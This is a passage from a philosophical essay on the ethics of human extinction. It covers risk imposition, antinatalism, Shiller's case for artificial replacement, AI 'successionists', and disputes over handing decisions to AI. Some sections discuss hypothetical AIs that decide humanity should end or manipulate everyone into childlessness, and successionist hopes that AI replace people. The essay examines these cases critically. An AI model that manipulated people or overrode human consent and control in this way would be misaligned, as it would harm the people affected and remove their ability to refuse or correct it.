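Other research looks at machines more broadly. Hidalgo's *How Humans Judge Machines* reports experiments that randomly assigned 5,904 people to judge either a machine's actions or a human's. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, study how people judge causes, blame and foreseeability when an AI system is one link in a chain of events that leads to harm. Their study is closer to the question of how to divide responsibility between systems, users and developers, but neither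 project compares causes of extinction.

Torres has also surveyed philosophers about extinction. *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, the announcement on Daily Nous, describes an anonymous questionnaire of roughly 50 questions, intended to find out how far the circumstances of extinction affect whether it would be good or bad, right or wrong. The results do not appear to have been published, and they would need careful reading because respondents criticized the questions. One pointed out that saying a world without humanity "would, all things considered, be good" could mean that it is good in itself or that it is better than a world with people. Another said that many questions called for predictions that nobody was qualified to make.

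A better experiment would keep the deaths and the later history of the world the same and change only the cause. Participants would also rate separately how bad the outcome was and how wrong anyone's conduct was, since people given only one scale might use it to express anger at the culprit.

### Putting everyone at risk

People who build dangerous technology rarely expect to kill everyone, and more often accept a small chance of doing so. Accepting that chance does not turn doing harm into allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on doing harm gives the example of a poisoner who adds small amounts of poison to someone's meals, with a 20 per cent chance that it won't work. If the victim dies, the poisoner has killed her, even though her death was never certain.

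It is harder to say what is wrong with imposing a risk when nothing happens. Suppose a project exposes every person alive to a one-in-a-million chance of death. If each person's chance is independent of everyone else's, about 8,200 people will almost certainly die. If everyone's chance depends on the same event, very probably no one will die, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that all 8.2 billion people will. Each person's risk and the average number of deaths are the same in both cases. An equivalence theorist who cares only about that average should think the two projects equally bad. On Sagan's figures, the second would also prevent an average of 500 million future lives.

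Those who take the risk may point out that people endanger one another all the time. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who have not agreed to it, and if each person could veto every risk, nobody could do much. But people accept ordinary risks partly because they are tiny and partly because nearly everyone imposes and benefits from them. A project that could kill everyone fits this description poorly, because a few people impose the risk and the rest cannot avoid it.

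Shared benefits may still justify some risk. Suppose a project has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone but might also produce new medicines. A dying man with a year to live has a 10 per cent chance that the medicines will give him another 30 years, so the project adds about three years to his life expectancy. A healthy young woman expects to live another 55 years. The risk takes about six and a half months off her life expectancy, and the medicines add perhaps three months. If we compare only their personal stakes, his claim is much stronger than hers, and the project should go ahead.

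The distinction between doing and allowing favours the woman. If the project stops, the researchers fail to save the man from his illness, but if it continues, they expose her to a danger they created. Quinn argued that a person's body would not really be his own if others could harm him whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose. This is a serious objection to justifying her risk merely by the man's benefit. It also applies to developers' hope that the people they save will make up for those they endanger. Woollard and colleagues note a related argument by Mogensen and MacAskill that doing good lacks the special moral significance of doing harm.

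Quinn did not think the right against harm was absolute, so the woman's objection need not be a veto. But it does mean that the researchers need a stronger justification than a favourable balance of gains and losses, and that they must look for a safer way to get the same benefit. If five more years of work would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to one in a hundred thousand, the dying man would have a strong personal complaint about the delay, but the delay would prevent about 82 million expected deaths among people alive today.

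## Judging the means, the consent and the right to decide

Researchers who hope for new medicines may accept a risk of extinction to get them. Pro-extinctionists would prefer extinction itself, so they have to say how people could permissibly bring it about and who would have to agree. Other people need to answer these questions too, because someone who thinks the world would be no worse without humanity can still object to a particular way of ending it.

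### Killing off and dying off

In *Better Never to Have Been*, Benatar distinguishes two ways a species can end. In killing-extinction, people or natural forces kill its members until none are left. In dying-extinction, its members live out their lives and nobody replaces them. The two can overlap, as when hunters kill so many animals that the rest cannot breed fast enough to recover. The asteroid and pathogen cases are killing-extinctions, and the childlessness case is a dying-extinction.

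Benatar thinks a programme of killing humans, which he calls "speciecide", would raise moral problems that dying out would not. Killing cuts lives short, which his asymmetry between pleasure and pain does not justify. It also wrongs the victims, whereas nobody has done wrong when an old woman dies of natural causes. A few fringe groups have endorsed killing everyone, but most pro-extinctionists reject it.

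A dying-extinction can also be wrong, for instance if a government sterilises everyone against their will. Benatar would not support this, because he holds that, at least for now, people should have a legal right to reproductive freedom. He offers his conclusions as advice on how to use that right.

Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, condemned even a voluntary end to humanity, writing that for a utilitarian, a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". He did not object to celibacy as such, because one person can safely stay childless when there is no danger that everyone else will. Sidgwick and Benatar could therefore agree that a particular couple may remain childless, but they disagree about whether every couple may.

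The word "crime" is hard to defend. If no couple has a duty to have a child, it is unclear who commits the crime when they all decline. Sidgwick could answer that the freedom to stay childless depends on other people having children, so couples acquire a duty once too few others do. But that duty would fall on the last fertile women, who would have to bear children they did not want because everyone else had stopped.

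### Sparing the last generation

Benatar expects the last generation to suffer because they will have no future to hope for and, as they age, no younger people to grow food, keep order, run hospitals or bury the dead. He is not sure that they would suffer more than many people in every generation already do. Even so, he considers a gentler route, phased extinction, in which people keep having some children so that the population shrinks gradually and far fewer people are left in the last generation.

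The table compares two routes using illustrative figures. The figures assume that the 8.2 billion people alive now are one generation, that each later generation takes 30 years and that nobody dies early. If each woman has one child, every generation is about half the size of the one before. A population that is too small lacks the genetic diversity to sustain itself, and estimates of the minimum size range from about 150 people to about 40,000.

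| | Nobody has children | Each woman has one child |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the end | About 120 years | Below 40,000 people after 18 generations (540 years), below 150 after 26 (780 years) |
| People born in the meantime | None | About 8.2 billion |
| Who must keep choosing it | Everyone alive now, including today's children once they grow up | 18 to 26 generations in a row |
| Who bears the costs | Mainly today's children, who will be old when nobody is young | Every generation, since each has twice as many parents as members |

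Benatar believes that every new life harms the person who lives it, so he can accept the one-child route only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose 2 billion people alive today, roughly the number of children under 15, would live long enough to suffer as the last people if births stopped at once. Halving each generation would spare them this, but it would create 8.2 billion other people. Total harm would be lower only if being among the last added more than 4.1 times as much harm as an ordinary life contains (8.2 ÷ 2).

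If the population declined faster, fewer people would be born. If each generation were a tenth the size of the one before, only about 900 million more people would ever be born, and the extra harm to each of the last people would need to be only about half the harm in an ordinary life. But each young adult would have ten elders to support, so a faster decline would not spare today's children much.

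Benatar considers other principles besides minimising total harm. He finds minimising average harm less plausible, because it implies that 12 billion bad lives are no worse than 6 billion equally bad ones. Some people would object to phased extinction whatever the totals. It is wrong to take someone's healthy kidney by force, even if the patient who needs it would gain more than the donor would lose, and it might be wrong in the same way to create people so that they can look after us in our old age. Benatar does not choose between minimising total harm and respecting a right against such treatment. He also leaves open whether phased extinction would reduce harm enough to satisfy either principle.

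Someone who thinks most lives are good can more easily justify phased extinction, because they would expect most of the 8.2 billion additional people to be glad to have lived. But that person has less reason to want humanity to end at all.

The totals also don't show that an agreement to stop having children would be much harder on some people than on others. Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018) criticises Benatar for treating the last people as statistical units, although access to the essentials of life varies enormously around the world. A rich country with savings, machinery and stores of medicine could keep its hospitals open for years after those in a poor country had closed. The poorest countries also have the youngest populations, so a large share of the last people would live where old age without help would be hardest.

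### Relying on volunteers

The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks everyone to stop having children. Les Knight, an American environmental activist, began publishing its newsletter in 1991. He believes that humans are incompatible with the biosphere and that other species will recover only when we are gone. The movement, whose slogan is "May we live long and die out", rejects compulsory population control and mass suicide. Knight objects to force partly because he doubts it would reduce the human population for good, given that humanity has survived wars, famines and epidemics.

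Knight expects the last people to live comfortably in something like the Garden of Eden and to be proud of what they have accomplished. The journalist Brian Bethune suspects they would lose the will to live. Knight may be right about the first few decades, when a shrinking population would have plenty of land and housing, but he does not explain who would look after people in their nineties.

The movement is a loose network with no list of members. Its mailing list had just under 400 subscribers in 1995 and 230 in 2001, but Knight counts anyone who agrees with him as a member and puts the number in the millions. Some self-described members do not want humanity to die out.

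Knight admits that the movement is unlikely to succeed. If 99 per cent of people had no children, the remaining 82 million would still be about 2,000 times the highest estimate of the minimum viable population, which is 40,000. If the women among them and their female descendants had four children each, the population would exceed 8.2 billion again within seven generations. Voluntary childlessness would bring the population below 40,000 only if no more than about one person in 200,000 refused. If 150 people are enough to sustain a population, the limit is about one in 55 million.

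With the one-child route, the population would age less abruptly, but people would have to support it for centuries. People alive today can start the decline but cannot bind their descendants to finish it. If each generation has a 90 per cent chance of keeping to one child per woman, the chance that 18 generations in a row will do so is about 15 per cent, and for 26 generations it is about 6 per cent.

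### Who would have to agree

If everyone else plans to end humanity by having no children, a woman who wants children can prevent this, but that does not entitle them to stop her. They can remain childless without her cooperation, whereas extinction requires her to give up something she wants. She may complain that their choice will leave her children without enough teachers and nurses, but forcing them to have children would burden them far more than their childlessness burdens her.

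Children can't consent when adults begin a voluntary extinction, even though they would bear most of the burden. But adults can't complete it without them, since today's infants will grow up able to have children. The free decision in the childlessness case is therefore a series of decisions over about 50 years, and girls born this year would be among the last to make them. Growing up among adults who had already decided, while maternity wards and primary schools closed, would limit their freedom even if nobody threatened them.

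Governments already try to influence whether people have children, mostly by encouraging them to. Benatar describes a Japanese proposal to spend 3.1 billion yen on parties, boat cruises and hiking trips where single people could meet, and an Australian treasurer who urged people to have one child for the husband, one for the wife and one for the country. Few would say that Australians who took this advice had children against their will. By the same standard, a government could advertise the advantages of childlessness or pay for contraception without making anyone's choice involuntary, but fining people or firing them for having children would be coercion.

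A majority vote would not give a government the right to impose childlessness. If 60 per cent of the world's people voted for it, the government would still be imposing their decision on the other 3.3 billion. Majorities have to decide some matters for everyone, such as which side of the road to drive on, but couples can decide separately whether to have children. Many of the people with the most to lose would also be too young to vote.

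Benatar thinks democracies are biased towards having children. Every group has an incentive to produce more future voters, so people committed to childlessness can never win in the long run. This bias is a reason not to treat a vote for survival as good evidence that survival is best. But it doesn't give the childless minority a right to decide for everyone, because people keep their right to refuse even if the majority's judgment is biased.

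Antinatalists can also appeal to consent, because nobody agrees to be born. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes a "Hypothetical Consent Argument" among the main arguments for antinatalism. An example from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin helps explain it. A rich man who has no other way to share his wealth drops gold from a plane onto an inhabited island, and a piece breaks someone's arm. The injured man ends up much richer, but he still seems to have a complaint, because the donor hurt him to give him something he had not asked for and did not need. On this argument, parents do something similar when they expose a child to pain and death for the sake of pleasures it would not have missed had it never been born.

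The comparison is somewhat persuasive, but the islander was already alive when the gold hit him, while a child does not exist before being created. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that parents do wrong by having children, not that other people may stop them. It is often wrong to break a promise to a friend, for example, but other people may not use force to make you keep it.

### Persuasion by a superior intelligence

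In 2017 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger described a superintelligent AI that wishes people well and knows far more than they do, including about their minds. It concludes that beings like us suffer more than we enjoy life, that an evolved bias in favour of existence prevents us from recognising this, and that nobody can suffer from never existing. It therefore decides that it would be kindest for there to be no more of us. Metzinger calls this "benevolent artificial anti-natalism" and presents it as a thought experiment, not a forecast.

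The AI's knowledge might be a good reason to take its conclusion seriously, but it would not give the AI permission to act. A surgeon may know much better than her patient whether an operation is in his interest, but she still needs his consent. She must not ignore a refusal just because she can attribute it to fear. If the AI treated every refusal as a symptom of bias, no refusal could count, and asking for consent would be pointless.

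Torres describes a variant in which the AI uses only persuasion to convince everyone that Benatar's asymmetry is correct, so people stop having children and die out over 120 years. Torres suggests that equivalence theorists would presumably not object if the arguments were genuinely good and nobody was coerced. But in the same example, Torres attributes the AI's success to a "superpower" of social manipulation, and manipulation can undermine consent without coercion.

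One way to tell argument from manipulation is to ask whether the AI could just as easily have convinced everyone of the opposite. If so, their agreement is no evidence that antinatalism is true. Another is to ask whether people would still agree if they learned exactly how the AI had changed their minds. Unanimity would itself be suspicious, since philosophers have disagreed about the value of life for centuries. The same doubts would apply if an AI persuaded people to let it replace them.

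An AI could pass both tests, perhaps by publishing its reasoning, helping people find the best objections and giving them time to reconsider. Universal agreement would then be as legitimate as agreement reached in any other way. But after such a process, 8.2 billion people would be unlikely to agree on anything, and an AI that wanted extinction soon would have a motive to skip these steps.

### Acts that make extinction more likely

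Most people who would prefer extinction will never be able to bring it about, but their views may still affect ordinary decisions. In *Permissible moderate paths to human extinction*, a work in progress, Knutsson (2022) asks what people may permissibly do if they think that extinction would be less bad than continued existence, or just that some things are more important than preventing it. He leaves aside killing, sabotage and forced sterilisation. His examples of moderate acts include arguing that governments should spend less on settling space and more on preventing violence, and helping to decide whether the benefits of a new biotechnology justify some risk of extinction.

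He argues that publishing a book, advising an official or working in research is generally permissible. He does not defend more dubious ways of seeking influence, such as lobbying or leaving out inconvenient facts. But he argues that if any of these acts is permissible for people who want humanity to survive, it is also permissible for people who do not, unless something about their views makes it wrong. He considers several reasons why it might be wrong and finds all of them weak.

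One possible reason is that the views themselves are objectionable, as racist views are. Knutsson answers that people can hold them out of concern for those who suffer most. He also responds to the charge that such ideas are dangerous, saying that the opposite ideas can be dangerous too. Bostrom, for example, has discussed preventive imprisonment and the continuous surveillance of everyone on Earth as ways to reduce existential risk.

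Another objection is that officials should act on the public's wishes. Knutsson thinks officials have some freedom to use their own judgment, and the objection hardly applies to people outside government. He grants that an employee whose job is to watch for asteroids may have no right to let one hit the Earth, but he sees no reason why someone with these views could not do the job properly.

The argument is convincing for speech, since people who think extinction would be less bad than survival may say so and others can answer them. It is less convincing for decisions that put other people at risk. Suppose a biotechnology would save 100 million lives but had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, which is 82 million expected deaths. If we leave aside the right not to be harmed, an adviser who cares only about people alive now could recommend it, but one who also counts Sagan's estimate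 of future lives could not. They would have the kind of ordinary disagreement about priorities that Knutsson describes.

If the chance is 2 per cent, the expected number of deaths is 164 million, and both advisers should reject the technology. But a third adviser, who thinks that ending humanity would be worth all the deaths, might prefer the greater risk. The public could reasonably object to his taking part in the decision, because he would count the chance of extinction, which would kill them, in the technology's favour. This objection does not apply to an adviser who would prefer a peaceful extinction but counts every death as a loss. Knutsson thinks these people can be open about their views, which would at least allow others to take those views into account.

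Knutsson also considers acts mostly one at a time. An official who votes against an asteroid survey may just want the money spent on hospitals. If fifty officials agree to vote against every such survey because they hope an asteroid will arrive unnoticed, each vote is still an ordinary act, but the officials are together carrying out a plan to let everyone die.

### Deciding despite disagreement

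Sidgwick and Benatar cannot both be right about universal childlessness, and nobody can be certain which of them is wrong. Multiplying what is at stake on each view by the probability that the view is correct does not help much. On Sagan's figures, a supporter of the total view believes that extinction would prevent 500 trillion good lives, while Benatar believes that it would spare 500 trillion people a serious harm. With so much at stake on both sides, the result depends on how likely each view is and on how to compare a good on one theory with a harm on the other, and people disagree about both.

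An alternative is to ask which mistakes people could correct. If humanity survives and later concludes that it should end, it can still stop having children, but if it dies out by mistake, nobody will be left to correct the error. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that postponing an irreversible decision, such as building on a wilderness, can be worthwhile even for someone who cares only about expected results, because better information may arrive.

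Suppose that the future is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, and that a century is 1 per cent of it. Extinction now is worth 0, and so on average is continuing for ever whatever happens. Now add a one-in-ten chance that, if the future is bad, people will realise this within a century and stop. The expected value of continuing rises to about 5:

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × [0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × (−100)] = 50 − 45.05 = 4.95

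A pro-extinctionist may object that people would probably not stop even if they realised they should, since a handful of refusals could keep humanity going. They might also lose the ability to stop, for instance under a permanent tyranny. If they have no chance of stopping, there is no option value. The result also depends on how pessimistic one is. If the future is 70 per cent likely to be bad, continuing is better than extinction now only if the chance that people will realise it and stop is at least about 58 per cent.

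Some pro-extinctionists have a different reason to wait. Eduard von Hartmann thought people still knew far too little to bring about the end he wanted, so he urged them to keep developing civilisation until they could end all life, not just human life. Someone who shared his aims would think humanity should not die out now, because other animals would go on suffering.

Option value counts much more against some means of extinction than others, because some give people far more time to discover that they are making a mistake. Killing everyone leaves no opportunity to reconsider. If everyone stopped having children, they would have 45 or 50 years to change their minds before the youngest women were too old to conceive. If every couple chose to have only one child, people would have centuries to reverse the decline.

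Against the case for waiting, Benatar argues that delay only changes who has to be last and adds the suffering of all the generations in between. In a stable population of 8.2 billion people who live for 100 years, each century of delay creates another 8.2 billion people. Even if only one in a hundred of them has a life worse than no life at all, that is 82 million people whose suffering nobody can undo.

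This is a good objection to the view that waiting does no harm. But people could prevent some of the suffering without ending humanity, by treating pain and disease better and by not having children who are very likely to lead wretched lives. The 82 million are a reason to do these things urgently, and perhaps for some couples to remain childless, but they do not entitle those couples to decide for their neighbours.

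## Judging replacement by artificial successors

Benatar wants no conscious beings to come after us, and Les Knight would leave the Earth to other species. Some people in the technology industry hope that AIs will take humanity's place. If the AIs had excellent lives, a supporter of the total view would lose the main reason for regretting the end of *Homo sapiens*, and on the wider definitions of humanity, humanity might not count as extinct. But this doesn't settle which ways of replacing us would be permissible, and it is far from certain that AIs could have good lives.

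### The children of our minds

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec presented intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, descended from our minds rather than our genes. A year later he described himself as "an author who cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last ...", as quoted in *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a hostile opinion article in Truthdig. He expected that machines would soon take over their own design and construction, and would then no longer need the human society that had produced them.

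Moravec's comparison of AIs to children makes replacement seem less frightening, because parents expect their children to outlive them and are often glad to see them do better. If AIs are our children in the sense that matters, it is no disaster that they will outlive us. But parents usually know that their children have feelings, and we may not know this about AIs. Children who kill their parents for an inheritance also can't excuse it by saying they would have inherited anyway, and the same would apply to AIs that killed us. Nor does the comparison explain why people should stop having human children.

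### Shiller's argument

The philosopher Derek Shiller tried to explain that in an article published in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction once it can create beings with much better lives. His argument has five steps:

1. We should make life much better for later generations whenever this would cost us relatively little, even if it means that different beings come into existence.
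2. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, love and creativity.
3. We will be able to give these beings much better lives than humans have.
4. The land, energy and materials that keep humans alive would produce more well-being if we used them for artificial beings.
5. Humanity could die out in relative comfort, so the cost to us would be low.

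Shiller calls the first step the Future Beneficence Principle, and derives it from a principle that most people already accept, that it is wrong to enrich ourselves slightly by badly damaging the lives of later generations. This holds even if those people would not have existed without our policy, as in Parfit's example of carelessly buried nuclear waste. Shiller argues that it is hard to accept this principle and reject his own. Because of the non-identity problem, we can seldom make any particular person in the far future better or worse off. A rule against lowering future well-being must therefore mean that we should not choose a lower level over a higher one, which amounts to a rule in favour of choosing the higher. He adds that nearly every large policy does some harm in the distant future, so if benefits could never make up for such harm, we could hardly do anything.

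This shows that benefits to future generations count for something, but they might count for less than harms. Shiller dismisses the distinction between doing and allowing harm as "highly suspect", though Quinn and others have defended it at length. He also needs to show that well-off artificial beings can replace our descendants. To do this, he extends the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that people choosing among possible children should select the one they expect to have the best life. Shiller thinks we should choose an artificial child over a biological one if the artificial child would have a better life, and that it doesn't matter what the child is made of.

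The third step relies on comparing design with evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made anyone happy. We therefore age and fall ill, want things we can't have, and are cruel to one another for arbitrary reasons, whereas a designer could leave all of that out of artificial successors.

Shiller suggests that artificial children could replace human ones over the generations, or that each human generation could be much smaller than the one before. He does not want anyone to commit suicide or to force this change on others. Artificial offspring would keep the last people company and might also run the hospitals and grow the food, which would remove much of the hardship Benatar expects. Shiller says that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but he does not claim that people have a duty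 to take part, and he accepts that a right to reproductive freedom may allow them to have natural children.

He answers three objections. The first is that imperfection gives human lives depth, since an achievement means little if failure was impossible. He replies that we are unlikely to have ended up with exactly the right amount of misery, and that we could give artificial beings whatever limitations would be good for them. Nobody teaches children to mismanage money so that paying off their debts will mean more to them.

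The second objection is that we could use medicine and genetic engineering to perfect human beings. Shiller expects designing a new kind of being to be easier than repairing one that evolution built, and even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space.

The third objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world, as pandas and whales do. Shiller replies that artificial beings could be far more varied than humans and might leave more room for other species. If people still want to preserve humanity for the sake of diversity, we could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

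The last reply undermines Shiller's conclusion. Suppose artificial beings could get four times as much well-being as humans from the same resources, so that an all-human world would contain 100 units and an all-artificial one 400. If humans kept 1 per cent of the resources, the total would still be 397. Nearly all the benefit comes from creating the artificial beings, and removing the last humans adds only 3 units. Shiller's premises might support a much smaller human population, but they give us little reason to aim at extinction.

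The fifth step is also doubtful. Many people consider having children one of the most important things in their lives, so giving it up would not be a small sacrifice for them. If only people who did not mind took part, the plan would respect everyone's wishes, but humanity would not die out.

Shiller allows that a sceptic may reject his conclusion and so reject one of the argument's assumptions. The sceptic could deny that anyone can create artificial minds or know that they exist, insist that humans have irreplaceable value, or hold that we owe future generations very little.

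### Predicting succession, welcoming it and accepting deaths

In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel calls people with similar hopes "AI successionists". The label covers several easily confused positions.

Some people mainly predict that AI will succeed us. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that humans could either merge with machines or serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. He preferred the merger. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* contrasts this with his more recent statement that OpenAI wants to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them".

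The computer scientist Richard Sutton helped pioneer reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and error. In remarks that Truthdig quotes, he calls succession to AI inevitable, says that AIs might "displace us from existence", and concludes that we should not resist. This conclusion does not follow, because even if some successor is inevitable, people may be able to influence when it arrives, what it is like and whether anyone dies as a result. Similarly, doctors try to prevent early and painful deaths even though every patient will die eventually. If people believe that nobody can stop succession, they may also not try, which would make it more likely.

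Other people welcome replacement. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly considers digital life a natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, is more selective. According to a report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life.

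Faggella requires more of a successor than intelligence. He pictures consciousness as a flame and humanity as the torch that currently carries it. A worthy successor would have to keep the flame alive and spread it further than we can, creating experiences and kinds of value that we can't imagine. He does not think that just any powerful AI would do, and *AI After Us* (Wright 2026), a recorded interview, covers which kinds of succession to avoid. The cosmologist Martin Rees also attaches a condition. In *Martin Rees*, an episode of his own podcast, Faggella sums up Rees's position as "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

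In 2025 Faggella held two symposia for sympathisers. About 100 people attended the first, in a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (2025) summarised Wired's coverage of it that June. The second, in September, was an invitation-only event at the New York Academy of Sciences. Samuel attended on the condition that she would name only the keynote speakers. She found staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI there, along with people from think tanks that influence American policy.

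She concludes that successionism is no longer a fringe view. Her report shows that some people close to AI development take it seriously, but not how many of their colleagues do. The people who attended Faggella's meeting did not necessarily agree with him, and he told one speaker, a former congressman who wanted AI to remain a tool, that they were probably in the only room in the country where most people would disagree with that view.

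A few of those present seemed willing to accept that people would not survive. One researcher at a major AI company told Samuel it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. A biologist hoped to merge people with AI and expected only a select group to survive. Both men were talking about what might happen to people alive today, not just about whether humans would be born in the distant future, though neither remark amounts to a wish to kill anyone.

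The position of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, is harder to determine. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Its newsletter has also said that members love humans and do not want to get rid of them. An article in Truthdig suggests that the friendlier statements are marketing, but they may instead reflect disagreement among members. Someone can be indifferent to whether future beings are biological and still want everyone now alive to be safe, but a movement that cares mainly about speed has little opportunity to ensure their safety.

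### Growing wiser before choosing

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has worked on AI risk, offers Faggella a different idea of a successor. According to Faggella's summary in *Joe Carlsmith*, Carlsmith proposes a civilisation that has become wiser, rather than a single superior being. AI would help people think more clearly, do better philosophy and find out what is actually good.

Carlsmith's proposal has a clear advantage over choosing a successor now, because people who disagree about whether humanity should give way to AI can still agree that it would be better to decide with more knowledge. The proposal does not rule out a future in which most minds are artificial, but people would get there by reflection and could stop along the way. But an AI capable of improving our judgment could also manipulate it, like the one Torres imagines talking everyone out of having children.

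A related suggestion is that if people hand important decisions to AIs, they should choose AIs that think carefully about ethics. Forethought, a research organisation, published an argument that AIs should be free to depart from current practice, because otherwise they might make the moral errors of the twenty-first century permanent. That worry is reasonable, but an AI that can revise its values could also change its view on whether humans should continue to exist.

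A public dispute in November 2026 was about handing decisions over to AI, which is different from being replaced by it. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of the AI company Anthropic believed humanity should eventually give superintelligent systems authority over some decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that society should not accept a "handover". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control and that the company trained its AI not to undermine human oversight.

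Amodei rejected the report the same day. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he wrote that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes and that people should not trade self-determination for efficiency. He distinguished an AI that governs from one that drives a car or designs a drug. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi accepts that Amodei has consistently held this position in public. But he doubts that any company has a stable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent AIs, and the only better alternative he knows of is not to build them.

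Nobody in this dispute proposed that humanity should die out, but people who no longer make the important decisions may be unable to refuse replacement later. A commenter on the forum essay *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* points out that this problem would be worse if the AIs governed well, because keeping people competent to take over again would look like a waste of money.

### Whether the successors would experience anything

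The arguments of Faggella, Rees and Shiller all depend on AI successors being conscious, and nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious. If the successors are not, replacing humanity with them is the empty-machine case.

Shiller gives a short argument for optimism about artificial minds. Neurons seem to control everything we do. If engineers can build artificial parts that perform the same functions and connect them in the right way, the result should behave as we do. We infer that other animals have experiences because they behave like us and similar processes produce their behaviour. Shiller thinks we should make the same inference about machines. He does not claim to have proved this, and he calls the view that we could never know whether artificial minds exist "a very reasonable stance".

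His argument works best for a machine that copies the brain closely. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, doubt that anyone will soon build such a copy, and expect successors to be intelligent robots that work in other ways. Similar behaviour would then be much weaker evidence. Large language models, which learn from human writing, can describe grief or the taste of coffee because people have described them so often.

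This also makes tests unreliable. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed asking a machine whether it thinks of itself as more than its body, and how it understands ideas such as reincarnation and out-of-body experience. A machine that grasped these ideas without having learned them from people would be an interesting case. Lavazza and Vilaça expect advanced language models to pass easily unless their training prevents it, and they add that a machine that passed could still be a zombie.

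We can reasonably act without being sure about other minds when a mistake would do little harm, as when we avoid hurting a crab that may not feel pain. But a mistake in replacing humanity would remove every being we know to be capable of human experience. If artificial lives would be twice as good as ours provided they contained experience, but had only a 40 per cent chance of containing any, replacement would lower expected well-being. Nobody would discover the mistake, because machines that experienced nothing could still convincingly report being happy.

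Lavazza and Vilaça think that successors without conscious experience would still be better than none. These machines could preserve knowledge and behave well towards one another, and they might even restart life from its chemical components and guide evolution towards conscious beings. That is a good reason to leave them behind if humanity is certain to die out anyway, but no reason to choose extinction when people could survive.

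### Loyalty to one's own kind

In 2015 Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism", or prejudice in favour of one's own species, because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. Shiller suspects that our attachment to humanity is a bias of the same kind as favouring our own sex or race.

The comparison with racism is fair in some cases. If conscious AIs existed and could suffer, it would be wrong to torture them for fun just because they were not human. But racism has victims, whose interests the racist ignores. According to Narveson and other defenders of the person-affecting view, if we decide not to create a population of happy AIs, we have ignored nobody's interests. A supporter of the total view will still think we have missed an opportunity to create happiness, but that is not prejudice, just as a couple who decide against a third child are not discriminating against it.

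Samuel defends loyalty to humanity on more general grounds. She writes in Vox that a thing is always valuable to someone, not from some cosmic vantage point, and that "we're valuable to us". If so, it is a mistake to ask whether the universe would prefer AIs. Her claim is hard to accept without limits, since slave-owners could say that their way of life was valuable to them. It is more convincing as a defence of people who merely decline to disappear. A man may love his daughter more than a cleverer and happier stranger, and he need not offer the stranger her place in the family, but he may not rob the stranger for her benefit. Similarly, people may want humanity to continue out of partiality and still owe decent treatment to any AIs they create.

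Shiller thinks engineers could reproduce everything about us except our naturalness, and he sees no reason to value that so highly. But on Frick's view, people can cherish humanity itself as well as its qualities, so even a perfect copy would not make up for the loss of humanity.

### Choosing which traits to hand on

Whoever creates humanity's successors must decide what they will be like. Lavazza and Vilaça discuss this choice for a world in which a changed climate or incurable viruses are slowly making human survival impossible. They consider successors as a response to extinction, and do not recommend that humanity die out to make room for them. They believe that human beings have intrinsic value, and that if people are bound to die out, they should save as much of that value as they can.

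They describe two kinds of successor. One is a robot copy of a particular person, like the copy of a sick girl that her mother plans in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. The robot would learn the person's manner, tastes and attachments by observing her, and take in her memories as stories, pictures and sounds. The other would not copy any particular person, but would have an average human psychology with some selected traits added.

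There would probably not be enough robots to copy everyone, so somebody would have to decide whether to copy the young or the old, and whether to exclude criminals. If rich experience matters most, writers or people who have suffered a great deal might get priority. Choosing character traits would be no easier. Lavazza and Vilaça suspect that a society needs some assertive and tough members as well as helpful ones, so making all the robots helpful and unaggressive might not work well. They also recognise that robots competing for scarce energy could become aggressive whatever their makers intended.

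Lavazza and Vilaça would let an algorithm choose, because they think majorities would find the question intractable and experts are biased. People would give it evidence about what helps societies to flourish, and could vote to rely on its answer. But they would still disagree, because somebody has to decide what counts as flourishing and which societies are good examples before anyone can train the algorithm. People who want successors to be devout and people who want them to be free of religion will disagree about that just as they would have disagreed about the robots. Lavazza and Vilaça concede that data and designers can be biased, and they ask for an algorithm that can explain its choices, but an explanation would not reduce the disagreement about what counts as flourishing.

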